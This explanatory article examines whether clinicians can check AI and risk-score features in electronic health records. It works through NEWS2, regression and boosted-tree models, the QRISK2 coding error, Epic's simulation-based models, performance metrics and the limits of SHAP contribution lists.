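# AI features in electronic health records: can clinicians still check the calculations?

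## What are the AI features in a health record, and what does checking one involve?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software that a hospital or practice uses to keep patient data and that clinicians use to order tests and drugs, write notes and read results. Over 99% of American non-federal acute care hospitals had a certified EHR in 2024, while fifteen years earlier fewer than 10% had gone fully electronic, according to *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026). It was published by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that runs the certification programme.

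Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, a doctoral thesis on machine learning in medicine, lists EHR data among the sources that have let developers train so many medical models. The resulting features score a patient's risk, fill in fields or write text. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of US hospitals had predictive tools in 2025 and 77% had text-generating tools. For tools built into the EHR, the shares were 57% for predictive and 61% for text-generating. The survey's definition of AI includes older statistical equations such as APACHE IV, an intensive-care score. The 57% does not show a decline from the 71% that ONC reported for built-in predictive tools in 2024, because ONC's count left out hospitals that answered "don't know".

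Whether a clinician can check such a feature depends first on how its output comes about.

### From the bedside to the screen

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes an invented but clinically plausible patient. A 58-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department unwell, lethargic and mildly confused, with vital signs only slightly out of range. A triage system trained on past health records rates her at low risk of deteriorating from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff delay her senior review to prioritise patients with higher scores, and several hours later she goes into septic shock. The case is useful for following the data, though it is not evidence of how often this happens. The figures in the next few paragraphs are illustrative.

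The calculation starts with measurements. A sensor on a patient's finger might record a pulse of 92 beats a minute, and a nurse might judge that she is mildly confused. The pulse is a count, so another sensor would probably give a similar reading, but the confusion is the nurse's opinion, and a busier nurse might have recorded the patient as alert.

The EHR then stores each value with a patient number, a time, a unit and a code for the kind of measurement. Mistakes at this stage are simple ones, such as a value entered in the wrong chart or a pulse taken at ten but not entered until noon. If a nurse describes a patient's confusion only in a free-text note, a model that reads only coded fields won't receive that information.

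Every few minutes, or whenever a new result arrives, a program selects the inputs, such as the patient's latest pulse, age and most recent white cell count. Often a value is missing because nobody has drawn the blood yet. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the program substitutes an earlier value, a typical value for the population, or a code that means "missing". A clinician who sees only the finished score cannot tell whether it includes a substitute for a missing blood test.

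Next, the model turns the inputs into a number. Its developers set the method beforehand, usually by adjusting the model until its outputs matched the known outcomes in thousands of old records as closely as possible. The outcome they chose, called the model's target, may be only a stand-in for what clinicians care about, such as a billing code for sepsis instead of sepsis itself.

Suppose the number for this woman is 0.07. The vendor or the hospital has set a threshold, perhaps 0.15, above which the software raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but interrupts staff more often for well ones. Her number is below the threshold, so the screen shows a green band, the word "low", or nothing.

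In the invented case, the woman's pulse was misleading because she had been taking a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. The infection therefore did not produce the fast pulse that the model weighted heavily. Every value and every step of the arithmetic could still have been correct. The case does not specify whether the model's inputs included her medication list.

### The kinds of feature

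The simplest risk score is a points table. CURB-65, which doctors use to judge the severity of pneumonia, gives one point each for new confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/L, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure (systolic below 90 or diastolic 60 or less) and an age of 65 or over. A confused 70-year-old who meets none of the other three criteria scores 2. An EHR can add the points automatically, and anyone at the bedside can check the total by hand.

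A regression score replaces whole points with fitted weights. The Revised Trauma Score, for injured patients, first converts level of consciousness, systolic blood pressure and breathing rate into codes from 0 to 4, and then combines them:

score = 0.9368 × consciousness + 0.7326 × blood pressure + 0.2908 × breathing

A patient with the top code on all three inputs has a score of 7.8408. If the systolic pressure drops to 80, its code falls from 4 to 3 and the score falls to 7.1082. Many regression scores also convert the weighted sum *z* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A sum of −2 gives a risk of about 12%, and a sum of −1 gives about 27%. Few people could do this in their heads, but a pocket calculator is enough, and each weight shows how much its input counts.

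Tree-based and neural models have no such single weight. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is the pulse above 100? is the patient over 70?), and a random forest averages the answers of many trees, often hundreds. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear adjustment at each layer. In both, the effect of a fast pulse depends on all the other values. An early warning of sepsis, which the hospital survey gives as a typical use of predictive AI, can come from one of these models or from a plain regression, and the screen looks the same either way.

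An auto-populated field is one that the software fills in by copying, calculating or predicting. The simplest example is copying last week's weight into today's form. A more complex one is suggesting billing codes from the chart, which Richwine and colleagues found in 45% of hospitals.

Generated text comes from large language models, which learn from very large collections of writing to continue a text piece by piece with what is likely to come next. The main example is the ambient scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. In the same survey, 73% of hospitals had a tool for this, the most common use of AI, and 34% used AI to draft discharge summaries. A clinician checks a draft note by comparing its sentences with the conversation or the chart, because it has no points to add up.

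### Four things to check

"Checking" a feature can mean four different jobs, and people who argue about whether clinicians can do it often have different ones in mind.

Checking the inputs means asking whether the feature received the right values, for the right patient and from the right time. Checking the calculation means asking whether the output follows from those inputs by the method the feature is supposed to use. Checking the rationale means asking whether there is good medical reason to think that these inputs, weighted in this way, are relevant to this outcome in this patient. Checking performance means asking whether, across many patients, high scores go with bad outcomes, or generated notes match what happened in the room.

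| Check | Bedside clinician | Hospital's analysts | Vendor | Regulator or outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes, for one patient, if the screen lists the values used | Yes, for many patients, from the database | Only with the hospital's data | Only with the hospital's data |
| Calculation | If the method is public and short | If they hold the formula or a working copy of the model | Yes | If the vendor discloses the method or the law compels it |
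| Rationale | In part: knows the patient, needs the target and the weights | In part: can study which inputs matter locally | In part: knows the target and the training data, never meets the patient | In part: can judge the design from the documents |
| Performance | No: sees too few patients | Yes, for their own hospital | Yes, where client hospitals share outcomes | Yes, across several hospitals |

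In practice, a hospital may lack the staff to do this, although in 2024 most hospitals with predictive AI told ONC that they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy. Access to the method also varies. Richwine and colleagues found that, among hospitals with predictive AI in 2025, 74% used models from their EHR vendor, 68% used models from other companies and 55% reported using self-developed models. They suspect that "self-developed" mostly means a modified commercial product, so fewer hospital analysts may have the formula than the 55% suggests.

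A feature can pass some of these checks and fail others, as happened with the woman in the emergency department. Her pulse was recorded correctly, and nothing suggests that the software miscalculated. The rationale was weak, because a normal pulse is poor reassurance in a patient whose medicine holds the pulse down. A doctor who knew about the drug and how much weight the software gave her pulse could have seen this in seconds. A performance check might have missed it, since a model can do well across thousands of patients while failing the minority who take beta-blockers. Conversely, a points table may make clinical sense in every line but sort patients badly in a ward unlike the one where it was developed.

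Even the calculation check differs between models. Checking a CURB-65 score means following the reasoning from start to finish, whereas checking a neural network means running the same inputs through the same software to see whether the same number comes out. That would catch a faulty installation, but it wouldn't let the person running the test follow the calculation.

### How people measure performance

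Studies of risk scores often report three numbers, which are easiest to tell apart with an example. In this example, 50 of 1,000 inpatients develop sepsis. A score raises an alert for 40 of those 50 and for 190 of the 950 who never develop it.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the feature flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 40 out of 230, or about 17%, so a nurse who answers these alerts will find sepsis in about one of every six patients flagged.

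The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking and does not depend on the threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not, in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score. The 50 patients who develop sepsis and the 950 who do not form 47,500 pairs. If the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 41,800 of them, the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.0.

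A score with a good AUROC can still produce many false alarms. If the same score were used on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and it separated sick from well as it did before, it would flag 8 of the 10 and 198 of the other 990. Sensitivity and AUROC would not change, but the positive predictive value would drop to about 4%. The AUROC also does not reveal some calculation errors. If a fault halved every score, the ranking of patients and the AUROC of 0.88 would not change, but every stated risk would be wrong and many patients would fall below the alert threshold.

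Researchers put most trust in external validation, which tests a model on patients and sites other than those used to build it, ideally by people with no stake in the product. Hospitals differ in how sick their patients are, how often nurses take a pulse and when doctors order blood tests, so a model may have learned patterns specific to one hospital. Even with external validation, outcomes are hard to count. If staff act on an alert and prevent the shock it warned of, researchers may count the alert as a false alarm.

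None of these numbers measures what clinicians do with the score. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The staff in the invented emergency department showed the second form when they deferred a review after a low rating. Where automation bias is strong, leaving the final decision to the clinician is a weak safeguard.

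### Why a feature may be opaque

A feature is opaque when its users cannot see or follow how it produced its output. In a 2016 paper on algorithms that classify and rank, Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. A company or state may keep the method secret. The method may be open to inspection but written in code or mathematics that most people cannot read. Or it may be so large, and so unlike human reasoning, that reading it does not help. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises the third source as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and human-scale reasoning.

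Burrell separated the three kinds of opacity because they call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this point to the governance of AI. Disclosure ends secrecy, but it doesn't help a nurse who has the regression formula and doesn't know what an exponent is. She needs training or help from a colleague in the analytics department. Neither disclosure nor a statistics course will let anyone work through a network with millions of weights.

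Writers disagree about which source of opacity is hardest to remove. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* argues that regulation can reduce secrecy and education can address lack of training, but that complexity is inherent to machine learning. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* takes nearly the opposite view, that secrecy is hard to remove and sometimes not worth removing, while software that explains its own outputs could help with both complexity and lack of training. Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper counts as a remedy. An explanation may help a clinician check the rationale for a score by giving her some idea of why it is high, but it does not let her redo the calculation. For that check, the first paper's pessimism about complexity seems right, at least for models too large to read.

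*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses terms from the philosopher Anders Søgaard to distinguish two kinds of opacity that result from complexity. Training opacity means that experts cannot explain how the data produced the model's internal settings, partly because small changes in the data, or even in their order, can alter the result. Inference opacity means that experts cannot explain why a particular input leads to a particular output. A doctor trying to understand a patient's surprising score faces inference opacity, and the vendor's engineers may be unable to explain the score either.

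Opacity obstructs performance checks least, because a hospital can compare last year's scores with last year's outcomes without knowing the formula, provided it kept both. The calculation and the rationale are harder to check without the formula, and secrecy can obstruct those checks as much as complexity can. In the invented case, investigators could not find out after the woman's collapse why her confusion had counted for so little, and the vendor declined to disclose the model's design or weights. They would have had the same problem if the product had been an undisclosed table of five items.

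## Can a clinician redo the calculation behind a risk score?

A clinician can redo some scores on paper in under a minute and others with a calculator and good instructions, but can't redo the newest ones. Even for the simplest scores, the arithmetic can be correct and the score still wrong if the software used the wrong measurements.

### Adding up NEWS2

Hospitals across NHS England use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, to watch adult patients for signs of getting worse. A nurse makes seven observations and looks up the points for each on a one-page chart, the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). The table applies the chart to an invented patient.

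| Observation | Value | Band on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths a minute | 22 | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 94–95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 105 | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse a minute | 112 | 111–130 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.5 | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

The College's companion chart, *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), calls for an urgent or emergency response from a team that includes staff with critical care skills when the total is 7 or more. When the total is 5 or 6, it calls for an urgent response from a clinician or team able to assess acutely ill patients, and critical care staff need not attend.

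Suppose now that the EHR adds up the score. The nurse has counted 22 breaths a minute but has not yet entered it, so the software uses the last recorded rate, 18, from earlier in the day. A rate of 18 scores 0, so the total falls to 5. The software added correctly, but the patient no longer qualifies for a critical care team. If the screen lists the seven values with their times, a doctor can easily see that the respiratory rate is old.

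Two other faults produce the same score of 5. If the record has no breathing rate, the software may count the blank as zero points, or it may fill in a typical rate, such as 16, which also scores zero. A person working on paper would handle the gap better. They would see that the other six observations add up to 5 and that the breathing rate can add 0 to 3 points, so the true total is between 5 and 8 and someone should count the patient's breaths.

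A new score can also be based on old measurements. For a patient with a NEWS total between 1 and 4, the College's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets a minimum of one set of observations every four to six hours. The Deterioration Index, a proprietary warning score from Epic, the largest American EHR vendor, runs every 15 minutes, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*. On a ward that kept to the College's minimum, such a score would run 16 to 24 times between sets of observations. The time printed beside the score is when the program ran, but the breathing rate used to calculate it may be five hours older.

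NEWS2 also requires someone to choose between two oxygen scales. The second scale is for patients whose lungs fail to clear carbon dioxide, and on it 94% on air scores 0 instead of 1. The invented patient would then total 6, below the emergency threshold. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) computed NEWS2 from stored records and chose the scale by rule, using the first until a blood test showed high carbon dioxide in a patient on extra oxygen, and the second from then on. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) used the original NEWS as a comparator instead, because a clinician has to choose the NEWS2 scale at the time. Two hospitals that both use NEWS2 could therefore get different totals for the same patient.

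### Regression scores need definitions as well as weights

Written out in full, the formula for a logistic regression score is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ))

where b₀ is a constant that sets the starting level of risk and each other b is the weight, or coefficient, of one input x. Whether a clinician with a calculator gets the same answer as the software depends on what each x means.

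The same published weights can give different risks, depending on how the software defines each input and fills in missing values. In an invented score with two inputs, the sum is −7 + 0.12 × breathing rate + 0.02 × pulse. The patient above has a breathing rate of 22 and a pulse of 112, so the sum is −2.12 and the risk is about 11%. But if the developers defined the first input as the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours, and it reached 28 last night, the sum is −1.40 and the risk is about 20%. If the software found no breathing rate and used 16 instead, the risk is about 6%.

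To recompute a regression score, a clinician needs the coefficients, the constant, which short summaries of a model sometimes leave out, and the unit for each measurement. American laboratories, for example, report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre, while British ones use micromoles per litre, which gives a number about 88 times as large. She also needs to know the time window for each input, whether the model uses the latest, highest, lowest or average value in that window, any cap or logarithm that the developers applied before weighting, and the value that the software inserts when a measurement is missing. For an input such as "has diabetes", she needs the list of diagnosis codes that count as a yes.

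A wrong time window gives a plausible result, so it is harder to notice than a mix-up of units, which often gives an absurd one. *Inaccuracy of cardiovascular disease calculators* examined software tools that apply Australia's 2012 cardiovascular risk guidelines to general-practice records, and attributed one difference between two tools to a date filter that only one of them used. The article concluded that unregulated versions of the algorithm might miss patients at high risk.

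### QRISK2, a public formula with private errors

From 2009 to 2016, a risk calculator built into SystmOne, the record system of about 2,600 GP practices in England, gave some patients wrong scores. The calculator was the software company TPP's version of QRISK2, a published formula that estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. GPs used the score to decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Anyone could run QRISK2 on a public website, but TPP's version could fill in the patient's details from the record.

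The fault lay in the diagnosis codes. British practices stored diagnoses as short codes, and the formula's developers and SystmOne used different versions of the code system. TPP said that some codes were missing from the tool before it went into SystmOne, and that converting the codes from one version to the other introduced more errors, Digital Health reported in *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). If the tool's list of codes for a disease omits the one in a patient's record, the formula treats her as if she did not have the disease. It can also treat a healthy patient as ill if the list includes a code that doesn't belong there. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) confirmed in a 2016 notice that the errors had raised some scores and lowered others.

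TPP found the errors in April 2016, according to *QRISK2 review process*, a letter to practices from David Geddes of NHS England. The letter does not explain what made the company look. GPs may have had hints earlier, as *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, an article in the magazine Pulse, reported that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months. Practices learned how large the problem was on 29 April. Pulse found that their first lists of affected patients went back only to October 2015. TPP disabled the calculator in May on the MHRA's orders, and a corrected version was running by 9 June.

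TPP estimated that the error affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each practice. The error was small for most patients, but it mattered when it moved someone across the treatment threshold, which was a ten-year risk of 20% before 2014 and 10% from then on. Doctors could not always undo the mistake. Some patients had been put on a statin because they scored above 10%, and they now scored below it. But the statin had lowered their cholesterol, so the new score did not show what their risk would have been without the drug. Geddes's letter advised GPs to tell these patients that nobody knew what their correct untreated score would have been.

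Under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), practices could claim £6.50 for each affected patient whose record they reviewed. The money came from TPP. If practices had claimed for every affected patient, the total would have been about £1.7 million.

In terms of the four checks, the formula was sound but the inputs were wrong. The website gave correct scores, and so did SystmOne if the doctor cleared the form and typed in the details by hand. For seven years, then, any GP in the country could have exposed the fault by recalculating an affected patient's score in either of these ways and comparing the results. Publication made that comparison possible, but it did not make anyone responsible for doing it.

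Occasional checking by individual doctors would have been a weak safeguard. If one score in fifty was wrong, a doctor who re-entered 20 patients' details would have had a 67% chance of finding no errors, and one who re-entered 150 would still have had a 5% chance. A software tester can do much better by inventing one patient for each diagnosis code and comparing the results with the website, which exposes a missing code directly. Even this takes persistence. *QRisk recalculation discussion*, undated working notes from the research unit LCBRU, describes an attempt to recompute QRISK2 scores for research. The writer was unsure which coding system the calculator expected, planned to submit codes from four systems to "see what comes back", and had to ask the developer why the calculator handled diabetes differently from the published paper.

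### Boosted trees: easy steps, too many of them

A boosted-tree model predicts by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. The developers fit the first tree to data from past patients and each later tree to the errors left by the trees before it, so each later tree makes a small correction to the total so far.

The arithmetic is simple, as an invented model with three trees shows. The total starts at −3.0. The first tree tests whether the breathing rate is above 20; it is, so the total rises by 0.5. The second tests whether the systolic pressure is below 110 and, if so, whether the pulse is above 110; both are true, which adds 0.3. The third tests age and subtracts 0.1. The total is −2.3, which the formula for turning a regression sum into a probability converts to a risk of about 9%.

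Real models have far more trees. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), Waxler, Blazek and colleagues at Epic, Microsoft and Yale allowed their boosted-tree models up to 10,000 trees, with up to six questions along each path, though training could stop sooner. At full size, one patient's score would take up to 60,000 questions. At one question a second, a clinician would need nearly 17 hours to check that score, which would probably be out of date by then.

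She would also have learned little about why the score was high, because breathing rate alone may appear in hundreds of the trees. Missing values make the calculation harder to follow too. The common software for these models learns, at each question, which branch to use when a patient's value is missing, so a blood test that nobody ordered can raise or lower the calculated risk by making thousands of small changes to the patient's path through the trees.

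The remaining option is to rerun the stored inputs through a working copy of the model. An analyst can also change one input, such as raising the breathing rate from 18 to 22 breaths per minute, and see how much the score changes. Rerunning the model requires the vendor's cooperation and a record of the inputs as they stood when the score appeared, because later corrections to the chart would change the result. Some vendors show the factors that contributed most to a score, but that list is not enough to redo the calculation.

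### Risks counted from simulated futures

The 2025 paper was mainly about Comet, a newer kind of model. Waxler and colleagues turned the records of 118 million patients into long sequences of coded events, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result, a prescription or the passage of a few weeks. They then trained models to predict the next event in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. Starting from a patient's history, Comet adds one possible event at a time until it has generated a possible future of a year or two. It then starts again from the same history and generates a different one.

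The risk is the share of these futures in which the event happens. Some runs reach their length limit before the end of the period, so the formula leaves out those in which nothing had happened by then:

risk = runs with the event in time / (runs with the event in time + runs that reach the end of the period without it)

Suppose the software simulates 60 possible two-year futures for a patient. Three include a stroke, 52 reach two years without one, and five end before two years without a stroke. Those five are excluded, so the risk is 3 / 55, or about 5.5%.

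Anyone could check that last division and, with enough time, count the strokes. Waxler and colleagues regard the simulated futures as a form of interpretability because a clinician can read which events led up to the outcome. This helps her judge the rationale. If all three strokes follow a diagnosis she has already ruled out, she has a reason to disregard the figure. But a network with up to a billion internal settings generates every event, and reading the futures does not show why it produced a stroke in those three and not in the others.

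Unlike the older scores, these scores also depend on chance. If the model's underlying risk for a patient is 5%, an estimate from sixty complete runs will typically be off by about 3 percentage points either way, so an unchanged record could show 3% in the morning and 8% in the afternoon. If the underlying risk is 1%, more than half of all sets of sixty runs would contain no event, and the screen would show zero. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Waxler and colleagues used 60 runs per patient to predict new diseases and 80 for complications of existing ones. Accuracy improved with more runs and began to level off at around 64, and the number of runs mattered most for rare diseases. To reproduce a score exactly, an analyst would need the vendor to have saved the random choices along with the inputs.

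The inputs also leave out much of what a nurse would look at first. The 2025 models took no vital signs or clinical notes, so the NEWS2 patient's fast breathing, fever and low blood pressure would have affected the result only if they led to a diagnosis, a test or a prescription. Laboratory results were entered only as one of ten bands. When a history was too long for the model, the software cut off the oldest part, including the patient's sex and age at the start of the record. A clinician checking the inputs would need to know where the software cut the history.

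The developers tested the largest Comet model on 78 tasks, using patients held back from training. In most cases it matched or beat models built for a single task. Its AUROC for predicting readmission within 30 days was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best alternative. It did worse than the alternatives at predicting heart disease and stroke in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the developers could not explain why. They did not test how accurate the predicted risks were within particular groups of patients.

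No hospital was routinely using this type of model in its Epic record by the summer of 2026. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic unveils AI model for clinical foresight* that Epic planned to let researchers try Comet in a virtual laboratory from February. The company's current model of this type is Curiosity, and Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity* describes tools that let researchers view a patient's projected futures. Twenty organisations were validating Curiosity in August, and Epic planned to release it inside the EHR in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). A Yale preprint on 3,000 patients sent home from emergency departments with abdominal pain found that Curiosity predicted admission after a return visit better than a conventional machine-learning model did.

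### What checkability costs in accuracy

Hospitals would have little reason to give up hand calculation if simple scores were as accurate as complex ones. Edelson and colleagues tested this on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals between March 2019 and November 2023. They compared how well six scores predicted whether a ward patient would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Patients deteriorated in this way in 16,693 of the stays (4.6%).

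Three of the scores were public points tables: NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three were commercial products: Epic's Deterioration Index, the Rothman Index, and eCART, a boosted-tree model. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each score's moderate threshold to catch about as many deteriorations as a NEWS of 5, and its high threshold to leave about as many stable patients unflagged as a NEWS of 7. The positive predictive values in the table are calculated per reading, not per patient.

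| Score | AUROC | Predictive value, moderate threshold | Predictive value, high threshold | Median warning time, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 5 hours |

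The performance gap between eCART and NEWS is a fair estimate of what these hospitals would lose by insisting on a score that a nurse can add up. At the moderate threshold, the two caught almost the same number of deteriorating patients, 13,989 and 14,055, but NEWS raised an alert in 41,540 more stays. That is about 24 extra patients a day across the seven hospitals, or three or four in each. At the high threshold, eCART caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS, about 9% of the total, with 4,809 fewer alerts. But NEWS gave earlier warnings at the moderate threshold, a median of 31 hours ahead, compared with 22 for eCART.

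The other two commercial scores, Epic's and Rothman's, are harder to defend on these figures because neither did better than NEWS overall and a clinician can't redo either of them. Hospitals that used them gave up the hand calculation without gaining accuracy, though how much worse off this left them is less certain. Edelson and colleagues note that Epic's index seemed to beat NEWS in two earlier studies, at Michigan and Vanderbilt, which used different definitions of deterioration. In their own study, they also computed eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored data, while the Epic and Rothman scores had run live, where staff could see and act on them.

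eCART's win also calls for some caution, because some of the researchers had helped to develop it. The paper also lists an affiliation with AgileMD, the company that obtained clearance for eCART from the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024. The developers had trained the model on data from hospitals in Illinois, so the Yale patients were new to it, but a test by a team with no stake in the product would be more convincing.

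It is unclear how much of eCART's lead comes from its boosted trees, which clinicians can't check. Edelson and colleagues credit the trees, but they also point out that eCART uses dozens of inputs that the other scores lack, especially trends over the past day. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) notes that NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and blood tests and raises many false alarms. A longer points table that included a few of these inputs might close part of the gap, and clinicians could still add up the score themselves.

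Waxler and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the type of model, because they gave logistic regression and boosted trees the same counts of past events. The boosted trees did consistently better on the tasks the researchers compared. But the regression could assign a weight to each of about 7,100 kinds of event, and no clinician would have worked through that calculation by hand either.

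## Does a list of contributing factors help a clinician catch a wrong score?

When a score takes too much calculation to redo by hand, many vendors show a short list of the inputs that contributed most to it. The list can help a clinician spot a bad input, but experiments so far give little reason to expect that it will help her notice a wrong score. A convincing list may make a wrong score harder to reject.

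### What appears beside the score

A typical ward screen shows the risk score in one column of the patient list, as a number on a green, yellow or red background. Clicking on the score opens a graph of it over the past day or so and a few of the inputs with their values, ordered by contribution, largest first. Some displays give each contribution as a percentage of the whole score, and a hurried reader could mistake "lactate 40%" for a 40% risk.

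*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller display. The system, AICare, estimates risk for patients with kidney failure and for pregnant women who may give birth early. It shows a graph of the patient's risk across visits and a list of factors with importance scores, and clicking a factor opens the history of that measurement. It also compares the patient with others and includes a short recommendation written by a large language model.

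### How software divides the credit

The best-known way to compute such a list is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It adapts a formula that the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For a risk score, SHAP divides the difference between this patient's output and the model's average output among the inputs.

Suppose an invented sepsis model uses three inputs, and its list for one patient looks like this:

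| Item | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 |
| Lactate 4.2 mmol/L | +1.2 |
| Antibiotic ordered | +0.9 |
| Temperature 37.9 °C | +0.1 |
| **Total** | **−0.8** |

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The sum *z* in a regression score is measured in log-odds, which the formula then turns into a probability. The baseline of −3.0 corresponds to a risk of 5%, and the total of −0.8 to a risk of 31%.

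To see where the +1.2 comes from, suppose the model's output is −3.0 with no inputs, −2.0 with only the lactate, −2.3 with only the antibiotic order and −0.9 with both. Temperature adds 0.1 in every case. Adding lactate first raises the output by 1.0, from −3.0 to −2.0. Adding it after the antibiotic order raises the output by 1.4, from −2.3 to −0.9. Lactate comes before the antibiotic order in three of the six possible sequences of the three inputs, so its average contribution is 1.2. The same procedure gives the antibiotic order 0.9, the average of 0.7 and 1.1.

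For a model with n inputs, the general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Twenty inputs can form more than a million sets, so the software usually samples some of them or, for tree-based models, uses a faster method.

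Most models can't run on lactate alone, so the software approximates this by keeping the patient's lactate, filling in the other inputs from a reference group of patients and averaging the results. The list therefore depends on the choice of reference group. A 70-year-old's age would probably raise her score relative to the average for a whole hospital and lower it relative to the average for a ward of frail older people, though her risk is the same in both cases.

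The contributions also don't convert into fixed amounts of risk. Adding 1.2 to the baseline raises the risk from 5% to 14%, but adding it after the other two inputs raises it from 12% to 31%.

### What a clinician can learn from the list

The list shows which inputs moved the model's output for this patient away from the average, and in which direction, but not whether those inputs are correct. If the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples, the list would still show lactate's contribution as +1.2.

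The list also doesn't identify causes. An antibiotic order raises a sepsis score because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, not because the order causes sepsis. That makes it a doubtful input for a score meant to warn them. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations but accept that a list of factors has a causal meaning only if the model does.

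A clinician can't tell whether a score is right by checking that the rows add up to the total. SHAP values add up by design, because the formula divides exactly the difference between the baseline and the output among the factors. A clinician who adds the rows and gets −0.8 has confirmed only that the software divided up the whole difference. The rows would still add up if the model had been installed incorrectly or if its developers had trained it on mislabelled records.

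Wrongly low scores are harder to catch with a list of contributing factors than wrongly high ones. The list puts the largest contributions first, so it leaves out an input that wrongly adds nothing to the score. In the NEWS2 example, the software used an old breathing rate of 18, which scored no points. A list of the top three factors would have included the fast pulse but left out the breathing rate, the one measurement that someone needed to repeat.

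The woman on the beta-blocker had a misleading pulse, which a list of only the factors that raised her risk score would have left out. A list that also included the factors that lowered her score might have helped by showing "normal pulse" near the top.

### When two inputs carry the same information

Urea and creatinine, two blood tests of kidney function, tend to rise together. If they always did so in one hospital's records, a model that put all its weight on creatinine would predict exactly as well as one that split the weight between the two tests, and small chance differences in training might decide which model the developers got. For the same patient with the same risk, one model's list would show creatinine at +0.8 and the other's would show creatinine and urea at +0.4 each, but neither list would be a better guide to the patient's illness.

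The split can also vary for a single model, depending on how the software fills in missing inputs. Statisticians can defend either of two methods, but they give different results for the model that uses only creatinine. If the software draws the missing creatinine from patients at random, urea gets no credit. If it draws only from patients with similar urea, knowing the urea is as good as knowing the creatinine, so each test gets +0.4 even though the model ignores urea.

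Filling in values at random also creates implausible patients, with severe kidney failure on one test and healthy kidneys on the other. The model wasn't trained on such patients, so its outputs for them are unreliable. According to Cinà and colleagues, SHAP can also be deliberately manipulated, and the recommended defence is to keep unrealistic cases out of the calculation.

Splitting credit among related inputs can also distort the ranking. If five related signs of infection together add 1.0 to a patient's log-odds, or 0.2 each, and her age adds 0.3, age tops the list even though infection counted for more than three times as much. Grouping related inputs would fix this, but someone has to decide on the groups.

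### The case against explaining single predictions

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) is one of two articles from that year that made the best-known case against relying on such explanations in medicine. It argued that current methods were unlikely to make AI trustworthy, transparent or less biased in decisions about individual patients. It recommended rigorous internal and external validation instead, and warned against requiring explanations for clinical use.

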